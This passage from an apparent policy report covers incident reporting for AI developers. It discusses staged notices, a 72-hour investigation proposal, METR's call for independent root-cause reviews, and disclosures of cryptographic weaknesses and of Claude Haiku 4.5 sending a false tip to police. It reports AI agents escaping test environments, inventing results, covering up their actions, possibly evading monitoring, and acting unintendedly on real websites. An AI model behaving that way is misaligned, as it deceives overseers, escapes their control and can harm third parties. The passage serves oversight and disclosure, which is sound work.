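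OpenAI disclosed its involvement the day after it realised that its own models were responsible, well within that limit. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised this, so a developer can easily meet this kind of deadline and still disclose late.

Governments can also learn about an ability when there has been no incident. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months. Employees who work on risk can report to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. But the summaries can be slow to arrive, and an employee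 may be unwilling to report their employer even with legal protection against retaliation.

Incident reports to California are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. This should make companies more willing to report early, because a mistaken report will not automatically become public. The exemption also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether companies report at all.

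Public databases use broader definitions, so the OECD monitor could list the BrowseComp case as a hazard. An AI system wrote the explanation in the entry, and the OECD warns readers not to treat that explanation as its official view. Such a listing makes a case easier to find later, but it can't serve as a warning to the authorities, because the monitor collects cases from news coverage, after they are already public.

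### Reporting a finding before it is certain

Developers can meet short deadlines honestly if they are allowed to correct themselves later, as they are under the EU code. After the first report, a developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must eventually cover the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures, but the developer doesn't need to know all this at the start.

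The same approach works for a surprising score. In the earlier example of a model that solved 45 of 100 hacking tasks, the developer could send three notices:

- On day 1, it sends the short warning described earlier, calls the ability suspected and promises an update in ten days.
- On day 11, it reports a probable ability, corrects the total from 45 to 32 and explains the correction.
- After several weeks, it reports that a different test and an outside group have confirmed the ability, or it withdraws the finding and explains why.

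Corrections need to reach everyone who received the first notice or heard about it second-hand. Each notice should list the checks that nobody has done yet. For instance, if officials had been told before the June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that nobody had tried the same prompts on weaker models, they would have known what to ask for. Explanations need the same caution as numbers. Anthropic, for example, had to revise its explanation of why its models had attacked real systems.

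The company's own procedures can delay the first notice. In OpenAI's governance framework, staff triage a possible incident, investigate it, and then use information from the investigation and repairs to report to the authorities within the legal deadline. That order suits a final report, but if staff also followed it for the first notice, they could easily spend the 24 hours they have in an emergency on finding the root cause.

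A proposal from August 2026 divides the work of the first 72 hours differently. In the first hours, the developer takes much the same steps as in the first two of the nine checks, and pauses access to the relevant part of the model where possible. For a suspected hacking ability, investigators then try to answer three questions:

1. Did the model produce a new exploit that works?
2. Did it really evade monitoring?
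3. Did any outside user receive dangerous information?

The developer ranks the possible explanations, gives its confidence in each and includes any disagreement among its staff.

Under the proposal, the developer can't certify its own account as final. An independent evaluator with secure access to the evidence checks the diagnosis and can recommend safeguards. Public officials then decide whether to halt access, warn other developers or contact foreign governments, and they record who made each decision, when and on what basis. The proposal leaves these decisions to officials because technical experts can estimate how likely an ability is to be real and how much damage it could do, but have no special authority to decide what risks and burdens society should accept. Officials therefore decide how probable the ability must be before they act, by weighing the harm of a false alarm against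 the harm of a miss, and compare the experts' estimate with that threshold.

By the third day, employees and users will have noticed that something is wrong, so silence will produce rumours. Under the proposal, the public would learn whether the developer has paused access, who is investigating and when the next update will come. Officials and independent evaluators would learn much more, but only people who need the technical details to fix the problem would receive them. Anyone who withholds information would have to name a specific risk, and someone would later review that decision.

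This proposal is an untested early draft, and the division is less clean in practice. An evaluator who can check only some of the evidence in three days has to decide which errors matter most, and that depends partly on the costs that officials are supposed to weigh. The developer also controls the evidence at first. Still, the separation would help, because the people who know most about a model usually work for the company that wants to release it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already separates advice from decisions, but both the advisers and the decision-makers are company leaders. The proposal also requires secure channels and trusted evaluators to be in place beforehand, because 72 hours is too short to negotiate access and confidentiality agreements.

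Finding out why a model behaved as it did takes longer. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents in a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to cover up what an agent had done.

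METR wants investigators to establish whether an agent deceived people, whether several agents worked together, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and which parts of training encouraged the behaviour. To find out, outsiders would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. The most thorough investigation would include retraining a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The Decoder reports that METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower early inquiries could give the public the basic facts sooner. A developer should therefore not wait to find the root cause before sending its first notice, or treat that notice as final.

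### The cryptographic weaknesses and the false police tip

Two disclosures from late 2026 differ greatly in how much the developers needed to check and whom they needed to tell. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, reports that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies found them while testing unreleased models and told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

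According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the US had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency, too, saw no immediate threat. On December 2, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards.

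This finding was much easier to confirm than most surprising abilities. Experts can confirm a mathematical weakness by checking that the attack works, whether or not the model recognised a test or had seen something similar in training. Confirmation also mattered a great deal, because governments and companies may have to replace software worldwide. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is a further reason for speed, since others may find them too.

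Because the companies had done no harm with the discovery, the incident rules in California, New York and the EU probably did not require them to report it. They still acted sensibly by first telling people who could prepare defences and withholding what an attacker would need. But this left the public to guess which systems were at risk. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), Bitcoin's price fell sharply even though the *Financial Times* reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Listing important standards that were unaffected might have reduced the guessing, but it could also have helped attackers narrow their search.

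The second disclosure involved an action that required no remarkable ability. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The tip had been marked as spam. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

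Anthropic judged the impact of these actions to be minimal, which seems right for a tip that went to spam. But the police had good reason to object, because a convincing false tip could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and only the police could make sure that nobody acted on it. They didn't need to know why the model had sent the tip or whether it would do so again. Anthropic needed only the transcript to tell them that its software had sent the tip by mistake and ask them to disregard it.

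The incident rules probably would not have required even that message. A false tip that harms nobody is not a critical safety incident in California or a serious incident under the EU code. Both sets of rules also require reports to public authorities responsible for AI or public safety, not to whoever received the model's output. Here the recipient was a police department, but it could have been a small business.

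A shorter reporting deadline would not have sped up detection of the tip either, because the clock starts only when somebody notices. The 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks has a separate limit of seven days for detection. An AI developer could set a similar limit by having staff or a monitoring tool review, within a week, every evaluation run that reached the live internet.
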